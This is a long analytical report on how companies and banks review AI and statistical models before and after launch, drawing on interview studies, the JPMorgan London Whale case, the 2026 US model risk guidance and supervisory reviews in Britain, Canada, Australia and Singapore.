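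None of the interview studies follows a system as it moves from a higher tier to a lower one, so it is unclear how often this happens. But they give reasons to distrust the descriptions. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, who plan a product and coordinate the team that builds it, and surveyed 303 people in product roles across several industries. In the survey, 77% said they or their team struggled to use generative AI responsibly because it was unclear what responsibility looked like. One interviewee said many people didn't know how to think about risk at all. Such people could easily tick "low risk" on a form without meaning to deceive anyone.

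Another interviewee described the many teams involved before a product goes to market and said he was "just trusting" that his colleagues had already approved it. If the reviewers trust the product manager's description of the system, each side relies on a judgement the other hasn't made.

Reviewers' own priorities can also leave a dangerous system in a low tier. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees chose projects partly to win support for their team, favouring products with many users, problems that were easy to fix, and crises. This helps a weak team survive, and attention to widely used products often makes sense. But at the retailer, the same approach would favour the chatbot, with its thousands of customers, over a tool that screens a few hundred job applicants, where a mistake could keep someone from getting a job.

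A committee that chooses to leave minor uses to the business keeps its authority. Aghion and Tirole likewise distinguish a boss who rubber-stamps decisions from one who builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters. The committee loses authority when the sponsoring team decides which uses are minor and nobody checks a sample of those decisions.

### Pilots that stay and conditions that lapse

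Companies have good reason to review pilots lightly, since a small, temporary trial can do less damage. But by the time the trial ends, stopping the system may have become expensive. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate may start a project without permission and the boss may stop it later at a cost. She then stops only the projects bad enough to justify that cost and lets the others continue, including some she would have refused at the start.

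Suppose the retailer's chatbot would cost the company $100,000 more than it is worth. Before the pilot, the committee should refuse it. By February, the call centre has let its temporary staff go, and replacing them would cost $150,000. Stopping the bot would cost $50,000 more than keeping it, so a committee that looks only at the company's accounts should let it stay. The committee still has the authority to stop the bot, but the pilot has removed the financial case for doing so.

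The evidence that pilots become permanent in this way is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. Interviewees for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) said that promising pilots often stalled in review or procurement and lost momentum, but they did not work for ordinary companies, and their organisations may be more cautious. In four of the 12 companies in *Agentic AI in Industry*, staff could do more with AI in experiments than the company had built into its regular production work, and those experiments had not slipped into general use. Interviews may miss experiments that did, though, because staff may stop calling a tool a pilot once they use it every day. Banks have a related problem when they use a model before their validators have finished validating it.

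Provisional approvals, which let a system launch on condition that its team fixes something later, have stronger support in the interviews. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees negotiated timetables that spread fixes over several releases. They insisted on essential changes immediately and gave slower ones a lower priority. This is often reasonable, but product teams typically plan for periods of two weeks to three months, and ethics work that takes longer or isn't among their formal goals tends to be postponed repeatedly.

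After a few postponements, the company may have nobody left who remembers the condition. Ahlawat and colleagues heard of models that no one fully understood because the original developers had left and the documentation was incomplete. Technology companies also reorganise often. An intern at one large company told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses in three months. Deng and colleagues report that teams struggle to keep documentation up to date as models change, and that it is often unclear whose job this is.

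Suppose the retailer's committee approves the chatbot on condition that it starts passing every refund request to a human by March. By March, the product manager has moved to another department and the lawyer who wrote the condition has left. The bot still handles refunds itself, and its approval is still valid. No executive decided to ignore the committee, so the retailer wouldn't record an override. None of the studies tracked conditions from approval to deadline, so they don't show how often conditions lapse. Some of the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied required new documentation whenever a product launched to a different audience, which at least gives reviewers a chance to ask about old conditions.

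### Who signs for the risk

How strictly a company judges a risk depends on who signs the risk acceptance. In the earlier invented example, the sponsor bore only a tenth of the loss from a failed chatbot, so she would launch at ten times the risk the company should accept. Suppose the retailer's charter lets "a senior executive" accept a risk. If the finance chief used to sign and the sponsor now does, the company may apply her looser standard without changing the charter.

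The interview studies describe product managers in much the same position as the sponsor, though they don't cover signed risk acceptances. According to Ali and colleagues, product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work needed, and they resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. Ethics staff had no authority to require changes before launch. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back a team that got in the way of a product launch. Deng and colleagues found many studies that reported similar pushback from leaders when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a system.

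Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. A team might build a fairness measure into the company's testing platform, but one interviewee said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Many ethics staff didn't know how product teams had weighed their findings, so they couldn't tell whether a team had accepted a risk or forgotten about it.

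Product managers often don't think the decision is theirs. Smith and colleagues found that they saw themselves as maintaining standards set by more senior managers, rather than as gatekeepers who could stop a product. They relied on other teams to raise ethical problems and often left the decision to managers above them. Engineers tend to assume that the product manager decides. A sponsor can sign a risk acceptance, and so formally take responsibility for the decision, while still believing that the reviewers or the chief executive really made it.

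Rewards also favour approval. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to responsible use, and one interviewee said that promotions were closely tied to shipping products. These answers describe how people perceive their incentives, not what their employers actually reward, and Google funded the study. But staff in the earlier interviews also worried that time spent on ethical concerns would hurt their performance ratings.

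### From reviewer to helper

Reviewers with little power to stop a product often present themselves as people who can improve it. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them "I'm here to help you make a better product". Ahlawat and colleagues found the same approach at other companies, where staff described ethics work as quality control, preparation for regulation or a way to avoid crises.

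There is a good argument for taking away risk reviewers' power to block launches and making them advisers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his boss's will withhold information if she has the right to overrule him, because the information may help her do so. If he has the right to decide, he loses nothing by telling her. Similarly, a product manager may tell an adviser about a chatbot's wrong answers but hide them from a reviewer who could block the launch. An adviser could then have more real influence than a reviewer who sees only polished summaries. The model also implies that this advantage shrinks as the two sides' interests converge, so a company whose product teams already trust its reviewers has less reason to remove their power to block.

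Ahlawat and colleagues think the approach narrows what reviewers can achieve, because companies rarely acted on concerns that didn't count as a quality problem or a legal risk. Everyone can agree that the retailer's chatbot needs fixing if it misstates the returns policy. But if it works well by drawing customers into long chats and recording details about their families, a reviewer whose job is to improve the product has few grounds to object, at least until a regulator gets involved.

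Some reviewers come to prefer the limited role. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees thought their main contribution was accurate analysis and that they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs. One was frustrated that product teams sacrificed ethics for speed, but still thought product managers should make the final decision, since a model also has to benefit users and be cost-efficient. This may be a fair view of a reviewer's expertise, or reviewers may have come to accept their lack of power. Either way, a committee whose members think like this will seldom use a right to block, even if its charter grants one.

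The helpful role is also safer for the reviewer. One man who had started AI ethics work at his company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to expose problems found around a launch, without any protection. He described the pressure on staff who must tell a team to "pull the plug" when they are often too junior to make that decision. A charter may give the committee the authority to stop a project, but it doesn't protect the career of the member who proposes stopping it.

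### How far is adoption pressure to blame?

Many of these problems are older than the adoption mandates that began in 2025. Ali and colleagues observed industry events in 2022 and published interviews in 2023 in which people already described launch deadlines, performance targets and teams that consulted reviewers late. Cost cutting added pressure too. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that during the downturn companies treated ethics teams as optional and cut them, and that product teams which had once cooperated might stop. A mandate can worsen an existing weakness, most directly by increasing the number of proposals, but no study has compared a committee's workload before and after one.

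Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that the race to deploy weakens review by shortening the time for it, leaving ethics staff with an advisory role and making it harder for them to take concerns to senior management, although the company keeps its public principles. The argument fits what the interviewees described. But the study covers Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop AI and compete partly by releasing models. A retailer's reviewers usually judge products the company has bought, and its executives may feel more pressure to cut costs than to beat a rival to market.

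The study has limits even as an account of AI developers. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews or internal records, and chose companies that faced strong competition and had known disputes over governance. With no comparison company under less pressure, the study can't show that pressure caused the disputes. Frimpong also found little visible conflict at Microsoft, yet treated the company as evidence that mature review processes are at risk too.

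Smith and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of leaders' priorities. They compared product staff who reported certain conditions at work with those who didn't, adjusting for company size and industry. Among staff who reported that leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds of having adopted each of eight practices, such as audits or bias tests, were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high. Policies on generative AI were associated with 14 times the odds of adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice fourteen times more likely, which overstates it. If 5% of staff without a policy tested their systems this way, 14 times the odds would mean about 42% of staff with one did, which is between eight and nine times the share.

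Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices, including audits and adversarial testing, but not reliably with protecting data privacy or documenting models, which a single manager can do with few resources. This suggests that checks requiring more resources depend on what leaders reward. But the survey recorded conditions and practices at the same time, so companies that already took AI risks seriously may have had both. The list of practices also left out delaying or refusing a launch. The survey had no questions about adoption targets, so a chief executive who demanded both responsible AI and a chatbot by the end of the year would count as committed.

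## Has model risk management in banks kept its power?

Bank model reviewers still have more authority on paper than most other AI reviewers, but they have lost some of the outside support for it. In April 2026 US regulators replaced the guidance these reviewers had relied on for fifteen years. The regulators still call for reviewers with enough standing to get models changed, but they dropped much of the detail about where that standing comes from and left out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents. No regulator or researcher seems to have counted how many models bank reviewers rejected before and after the change, so the case that reviewers have lost power rests on the new wording and on how managers will probably respond to it. Even under the old guidance, JPMorgan's reviewers gave way under pressure, and the bank lost billions of dollars.

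### Why banks are the strongest test

The retailer's AI governance committee has only the authority its executives choose to give it. Model reviewers in banks also had support from government examiners, who inspect banks regularly. From 2011, examiners could compare the reviewers' work with guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted the same guidance in 2017. If the head of a lending business ignored a reviewer, an examiner might ask why, and senior managers would have to answer.

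If adoption pressure can wear down bank reviewers backed by examiners, it can probably wear down committees without that support. But a bank team that resists the pressure may owe its success to the examiners, so it doesn't show that those committees could resist too.

Bank reviewers' judgements are also easier to make, because most of the models they see produce numbers, such as the chance that a borrower will default, that can be compared with what happened later. A reviewer who can show that a model's predictions were badly wrong is harder to ignore than one who thinks a chatbot might mislead customers.

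### How a model gets into use

Suppose a bank wants a model to estimate how likely each car loan applicant is to default. Its developers write down the model's purpose, choose the data and test the model. The bank records the model in its inventory so the reviewers know it exists.

The bank then decides how much scrutiny the model needs. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve separates a model's inherent risk, which comes from things like complexity and poor data, from its materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the output and what the bank uses it for. A model that decides on $2 billion of car loans would need a thorough review. If a model forecasts customer visits to a branch, the bank might only record it, monitor its performance and watch for signs that staff have started using it for something more important.

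Validators, who generally should not have built the model, check whether its design makes sense, including whether the developers had good reasons for the data they chose. They also compare its predictions with actual outcomes and make sure someone will keep monitoring it as customers and the economy change.

Banks can compare a model's predictions with outcomes quite precisely. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance alone would usually keep the total between about 170 and 230, so a total of 260 would suggest that the model is wrong. But a recession makes many borrowers default at once, so even in a bank, the lending business could dispute the reviewer's finding by arguing that the economy changed and the model was fine.

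Banks differ in who makes the final decision on a model. Typically the validators approve it, approve it with conditions or reject it, and disputes go to a committee or a senior executive. After launch, the bank keeps checking the model's performance and may adjust or replace it if its errors grow.

### What the 2011 guidance gave validators

The Federal Reserve issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7, and the OCC (2011) issued the same guidance to the banks it supervises. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, which the regulators said "depends on a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

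Incentives matter because a validator whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to examine the model less closely. The Federal Reserve expected that validators would generally have no stake in whether a model passed, and the attachment added that pay and company culture should support people who challenge models. Competence meant that validators needed the technical skill to find errors the developers had missed.

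Influence is closest to what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. In the attachment, the regulators said it came from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior management. They suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led the bank to change a model or how it used one, which is a better test of influence than counting refusals.

The attachment also said that staff in control roles should have authority to restrict how the bank used a model. They could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, with safeguards such as deadlines for finishing it. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to forbid the model, or allow it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. That comes close to giving reviewers both blocking power and stop authority. A chief executive could still overrule them, but might then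 have had to explain the decision to an examiner.

All of this was guidance, which does not have the force of law. However, the capital rules for the largest banks already included binding validation requirements in 2011.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its London traders held the portfolio, and one trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The bank's own task force reported on the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report in March.

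JPMorgan limited its traders partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the investment office's VaR exceeded the office's own limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Meanwhile, the investment office was finishing a new VaR model. Its staff believed the old one overstated their risk, and they needed approval from the bank's Model Review Group to replace it.

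The man who built the new model had never built a VaR model and did not get the help he asked for. Staff ran the model on spreadsheets, copying and pasting data between them by hand. The reviewers considered this process prone to error but approved the model at the end of January, on condition that the investment office automate the calculation. Neither they nor the office's own risk staff checked whether it had done so. The reviewers also relied on a small amount of testing by the office itself, and they did not keep comparing the new model's results with the old one's.

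People in the investment office had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly because the new model would end the breach. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook the flaws they had seen.

According to the Senate subcommittee, the new model immediately cut the office's VaR by half, from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk. The portfolio's net size grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. A better VaR model might not have stopped the traders, though, because they carried on even as the office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

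The spreadsheets also measured changes in default rates incorrectly. The model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheets divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct result would be 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.8%. Since the sum is twice the average, the error halved every movement it affected and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The task force could not tell how much of the fall in VaR the error explained. In May the bank went back to the old model, and its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR rose from $67 million to $129 million.

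JPMorgan's traders consulted the bank's reviewers, and nobody overruled them. The reviewers kept their formal authority and used it to approve a model they had reason to distrust, so a count of overrides would not have revealed the problem. The case is also a documented example of an approval condition that nobody followed up, which the interview studies of AI reviewers did not track.

It is less clear whether the case counts against the 2011 guidance. The guidance was ten months old, and JPMorgan did not do much of what it recommended, such as restricting a model with known weaknesses. A defender could say the guidance had not yet had time to work. But regulators also failed to support the reviewers when they needed it. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had told the OCC in routine reports about the breach and that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%. The OCC did not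 follow this up. Regulators acted only after the losses. In January 2013 the OCC ordered the bank to correct a list of deficiencies, including how it developed and used models, and in September US and British regulators fined it about $920 million in total.

The bank's account of itself calls for some caution. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, criticised the task force for going easy on Dimon. The task force wrote that its views about him were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached", though it did assign him some responsibility. Its findings about the model reviewers are easier to believe, because they embarrassed the bank and did little to protect Dimon. The bank had also admitted early that its controls were weak. In its July 2012 slides, *CIO Task Force Update* (JPMorgan Chase, 2012), it called the investment office's judgement, execution and escalation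 "poor" and acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio changed.

One case cannot show how often bank reviewers gave way. This one became public because it ended in a huge loss, whereas a validator who quietly stopped a bad model would leave no public record.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, known as SR 26-2.

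| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Quality depends on rigour, not organisational structure |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
| Use before full validation | Possible as a temporary exception, with controls | Possible in cases such as urgent business need, with controls |
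| Who hears about a model's weaknesses | Senior management | "Relevant stakeholders" |
| Board of directors | Sets the approach and checks that risk is tolerable | Not mentioned |
| Harm that counts | Includes poor decisions and damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Banks covered | All that the regulators supervise, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

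Much of model risk management survives. Validation still generally comes before first use, and validators still look at design, outcomes and monitoring. The Federal Reserve still describes effective challenge as the work of people with the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", which is a demanding standard if a bank takes it seriously. Much of the change is in how firmly the regulators word their guidance. They used the word "should" more than twenty times in the five-page letter of 2011, but only once in the 2026 guidance, in a footnote about tools that the guidance doesn't cover. In 2011 they wrote that banks "should maintain" a model inventory, and in 2026 they described keeping one as "common industry practice".

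The sentence in the model guidance most likely to worry validators is that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". It has less legal effect than it appears to, because examiners were already not to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance under rules the regulators adopted in 2021, which they cite in a footnote. The footnote also allows supervisors to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that come from poor management of model risk. But few lending managers know the 2021 rules, and a manager who wants to skip a validator's recommendation can now quote the model guidance itself.

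In 2011 the regulators already accepted that a bank might lack the data to validate a model fully before using it. In 2026 they gave "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validating it. They ask banks in that position to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned and choose controls such as limits on use. They don't set a deadline for finishing the validation or say who decides what is urgent.

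An exception for urgent business needs could matter a great deal under an adoption mandate. JPMorgan's traders had a business need in January 2012 that they no doubt considered urgent. If a chief executive has promised investors an AI lending model by the end of the quarter, the promise creates the urgency, and a validator who asks for another month would have to argue that the need isn't urgent. A bank can prevent this in its policy, for example by letting only the chief risk officer declare an urgent need and giving every exception an expiry date.

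The preference for rigour over structure could help or hurt reviewers. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a note from a consultancy, describes it as "a more flexible approach to organizational independence". A bank with two people who understand its models can let each check the other's work without creating a separate department. The 2011 attachment allowed something similar, since the regulators judged independence by actions and outcomes as well as by reporting lines. But in the 2011 letter they also judged the quality of validation partly by what the bank did about the problems validators found. The equivalent sentence now refers only to the rigour and effectiveness of the review. If everyone ignored a validator's excellent report, only the definition of effective challenge, a few pages earlier, would show that something was missing.

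The narrower definition of harm may matter as much. The 2011 definition of model risk included damage to a bank's reputation, which the Federal Reserve removed from its examinations in June 2025. The regulators now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Suppose a model that chooses letters for borrowers behind on their payments favours misleading but profitable ones. Compliance staff can still object under consumer law, but the model validator, who may be the only person who understands how the model chooses the letters, has weaker grounds than before.

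Regulators still expect banks to validate the models they buy, but they now describe the difficulty more openly. In the 2011 letter, validation applied "equally" to models built in-house and those bought from vendors. In 2026 the regulators acknowledged that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They still ask banks to understand the product's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and document any changes they make to it. Management Solutions thinks this strengthens expectations. In the 2011 attachment, the regulators also told banks to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. The new passage omits this advice, although a bank without an alternative will find it hard to stop using a model, whatever its validators conclude. The passage also doesn't cover the AI assistants that Microsoft and GitHub update by default, because those are generative.

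### A sensible correction, or a loss of leverage?

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government to promote a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to model risk so that banks would adopt more AI. It also wanted the regulators' staff to learn more about AI and drop concerns it called ungrounded. The request reflected a real problem, even though trade groups usually ask for lighter supervision. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or their examiners had been acting as if it did.

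Spending several days on every model can leave validators with much less time for the most dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large bank has 400 models, ten of which could cause serious losses, and its validators have 2,000 working days a year. If they spend four days on every model and divide the remaining 400 days among the ten dangerous ones, each of those gets 44 days. If they spend only one day on each of the other 390, each dangerous model gets 161 days, nearly four times as many. With that much time, a validator is more likely to find an error buried in a spreadsheet and to convince people that it matters.

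The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators designed the old guidance to address the risk of using bad models, and that the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. For example, criminals benefit if a better fraud model sits in a queue for six months. On this view, validators keep the authority that matters and lose only the power to delay unimportant things.

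The opposing worry is that managers will overrule validators more often. Suppose a validator wants to delay the car-loan model, and the delay would cost the lending business $0.5 million. If the business launched without validation and examiners criticised it, repairs and extra supervision would cost it $3 million. On these costs alone, the head of the business should wait if the chance of criticism is above one in six. At 25%, launching early has an expected cost of $0.75 million, so she waits. If the new wording makes examiners less willing to raise the matter and the chance falls to 10%, the expected cost is $0.3 million, so she launches, even though the validator's skill, title and charter haven't changed.

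The example leaves out the loss a bad model would cause, which also gives her a reason to wait. But a business head often bears only part of that loss, so the prospect of criticism may have been the deciding factor.

Regulators can still act on unsafe or unsound practices, but this power is a weaker substitute because they keep it for serious cases and often use it late, as they did at JPMorgan. It may also be getting harder to use, as the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025 to reserve the term "unsafe or unsound" mainly for practices likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

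The favourable reading is more convincing for small banks with simple models, where reviewing every model each year probably took a lot of time for little benefit. At large banks, where acting on validators' findings can delay a launch, validators seem likely to lose some leverage. How much they lose will depend on the arrangements each bank makes for itself, such as giving its chief risk officer direct access to the board. The regulators could find out by applying their own test from 2011 and asking large banks how often validation led them to change or restrict a model before and after April 2026.

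### Generative AI, and a request that has not come

The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of the 2026 guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Bank chatbots were not clearly covered before, either, because the 2011 guidance defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and an answer about overdraft fees is not one. In a 2011 footnote, the regulators asked banks to put tools that were more qualitative through "a rigorous control process". Under the 2026 footnote, each bank's own risk management practices guide the choice of controls. Validators who review chatbots have therefore lost some helpful wording, but they never had detailed rules.

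Model risk management loses more power over generative AI that produces numbers. Under the 2011 definition, a language model that reads loan applications and gives each a risk score would probably have counted as a model. Now, a bank that replaces a conventional scoring model with a language model moves the decision outside the guidance, even though the language model is harder to test and explain. Lending laws still apply to both.

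Commentators disagree about what the omission means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The other American Banker piece attributes the omission to the speed of change and warns banks against treating it as permission to do nothing. Both can be right, but a validator in a dispute with a product team needs something to cite, and the regulators' good intentions won't be enough.

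In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the regulators said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request would let banks and others comment before the regulators wrote anything new. More than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued it.

Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability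 Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people who described regulators stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

The most detailed federal document came in November, when the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", a term that a recent executive order applies to AI in general. The framework has sixteen components, including extensions to model risk management and independent challenge. For uses with serious consequences, the OCC suggests that banks may need more independent validation, more direct human oversight and tighter limits on what an AI agent can do alone. It would sort uses by their potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given the AI and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated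 model that only drafts internal documents.

The April guidance excludes both tools in that example. The drafting model is generative, and the payment agent follows fixed rules, so the regulators no longer count it as a model. A validator whose job covers only what the guidance calls a model would have no say over either.

The November framework helps reviewers somewhat, because a product manager who expects an examiner to ask who tested the payment agent has a reason to get it tested. But the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), says that it creates no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves. So a validator can warn colleagues that an examiner might raise a point, but cannot cite the framework as an OCC requirement.

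Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have the tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even without new rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general is less satisfied. The group wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from federal regulators, who excluded AI agents from their guidance over the past year.

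### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian regulators have brought AI into their model guidance. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. The statement defines models to include methods with qualitative output, so a bank would find it hard to argue that a chatbot isn't covered.

SS1/23 is also more specific about reviewers' standing. Banks are to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Validators should have enough standing to challenge models and take their concerns to the board or its committees. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should consider restricting the model or forbidding particular uses. It may use a model that has not passed validation only as a temporary exception supported by the relevant levels of management. A British trading desk in a hurry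 could still get an exception, but a senior manager would have to approve it, a requirement the JPMorgan reviewers might have welcomed in January 2012.

Like the American guidance, SS1/23 leaves out most small banks. It applies to British banks and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a broader guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It covers all federally regulated banks and insurers, in proportion to their size and risks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning.

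Neither the British nor the Canadian regulator has shown that its reviewers stop more bad models than American ones do, and the Canadian guideline is too new for anyone to know. Both documents set out expectations, not laws, so their effect depends heavily on how firmly supervisors follow up. They may still affect some American banks. A US group with a British subsidiary under SS1/23 has to satisfy the Prudential Regulation Authority there, and may find it easier to run one demanding process in both countries than to explain to its London validators why those in New York have less authority. US banks with no foreign business don't have this incentive.

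## What do supervisory reviews and documented failures show?

Financial regulators can demand documents that survey researchers never see. Since 2024, supervisors in Australia, Singapore, Britain and the euro area have looked at how firms check their AI. Some firms let reviewers sign off on a system before launch, but supervisors often doubted that reviewers knew about every system, understood the systems or could get them switched off. No supervisor published a count of the systems that reviewers had stopped. Failures at individual companies fill part of that gap. In the cases below, companies more often failed to examine the risk than overruled someone who had examined it.

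### Do reviewers know which systems exist?

*Beware the gap* (2024), a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), covers 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms that ASIC licenses. The firms listed 624 AI uses that affected consumers and were running or in development in December 2023. ASIC read the firms' policies, studied many of the uses in detail and met 12 of the firms. It picked firms it thought were likely to be using AI, so the review's proportions don't describe the whole industry. ASIC didn't test whether any model had harmed customers.

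Some firms needed extra time to put their list together, and ASIC suspected that a few had no central inventory. One firm required staff to enter every model in a register, then discovered while answering ASIC that some were missing. Under its policy, reviewers oversaw all of the firm's models, but they may never have seen the missing ones.

A second Australian regulator found a similar problem two years later. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined an undisclosed number of the largest ones in late 2025. It found that staff were using AI tools outside the approved controls, and that in many cases firms relied on written policies or on catching misuse afterwards, without technical barriers to prevent it.

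ASIC also compared how mature each firm's AI governance was with how much AI it used.

| | Little AI use | Significant AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Less mature governance | 9 firms | 2 firms |
| More mature governance | 4 firms | 8 firms |

ASIC was most worried about two firms whose AI use had outpaced their governance. Both were fairly small and neither used generative AI, so a firm can adopt even quite ordinary models faster than its reviewers can handle them. ASIC was less concerned about the nine firms with little AI and little governance.

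Fourteen of the 23 firms planned to use more AI. Thirteen of those were improving their governance or planned to, but only one appeared to have finished before its AI use grew. Reviewers at the others would be setting up their process while proposals were arriving. ASIC collected this information well before the adoption mandates of 2025, but was already worried that competition would push firms to add AI faster than they could update their controls.

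### Who approves a launch?

Seven of the 23 firms had a committee or council to oversee AI, or were setting one up. The better committees included executives from several departments and had clear authority to make decisions. The weaker ones met infrequently and had poorly defined mandates. ASIC doesn't say how many of the seven were weak or whether any had ever refused a proposal.

Reviewers also need a rule to cite when they object, but only 12 firms had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as discrimination. One firm's model was underestimating the risk of a group of customers, so the firm changed the model's settings, which raised the prices it offered them. Other assessments the firm introduced later suggested that some of these customers might have qualified for a lower price, but the firm kept using the model's results. ASIC saw no evidence that the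 firm had considered its legal duty to act fairly, and it warned that this kind of omission is a particular risk when firms make AI decisions without their risk and compliance staff.

Banks in Singapore gave reviewers a more definite role. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed a selection of banks in mid-2024 and described its findings in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). MAS didn't say how many banks it reviewed, and its account probably shows them at their best because it wanted to collect good practices for other firms to copy.

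At these banks, model risk staff typically played a key part in identifying AI, and sometimes had the final say on whether a tool counted as AI. Otherwise, a team could avoid review by calling its tool something else. Developers usually proposed fixes for the problems validators found, and the validators had to agree to the fixes before launch. Staff responsible for technology, data, legal and compliance, and outsourcing then confirmed that the other checks had taken place and signed off. Anyone who refused to sign could presumably hold up the launch, but MAS doesn't describe what happened when somebody did.

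One bank had independent validators examine all of its AI, in more depth where the risk was higher. Most of the other banks used independent validators only for higher-risk AI and left the rest to peer reviewers, usually developers from another team in the same unit or reporting line. Peer reviewers can catch coding errors, but they may report to the same manager who wants the model launched.

The choice of risk tier therefore decides whether a model gets an independent reviewer, and British supervisors found signs that banks sometimes choose the wrong tier. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) met chief risk officers from 21 firms (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The PRA's slides for those meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe firms whose inventories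 did not match their own tiering policies. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the inventory listed AI models as low.

The PRA's finding is some of the better evidence that systems get moved to lower risk tiers, since none of the interview studies of AI reviewers tracked a system through such a change. But the PRA didn't say how many firms had the problem or whether anyone had lowered a rating on purpose. Copying an old rating into a new form would have produced the same mismatch. The PRA also pointed out that a technique can look minor in each of several loan portfolios and still be a serious risk to the bank if all of them use it. A reviewer who receives one proposal at a time is likely to miss that.

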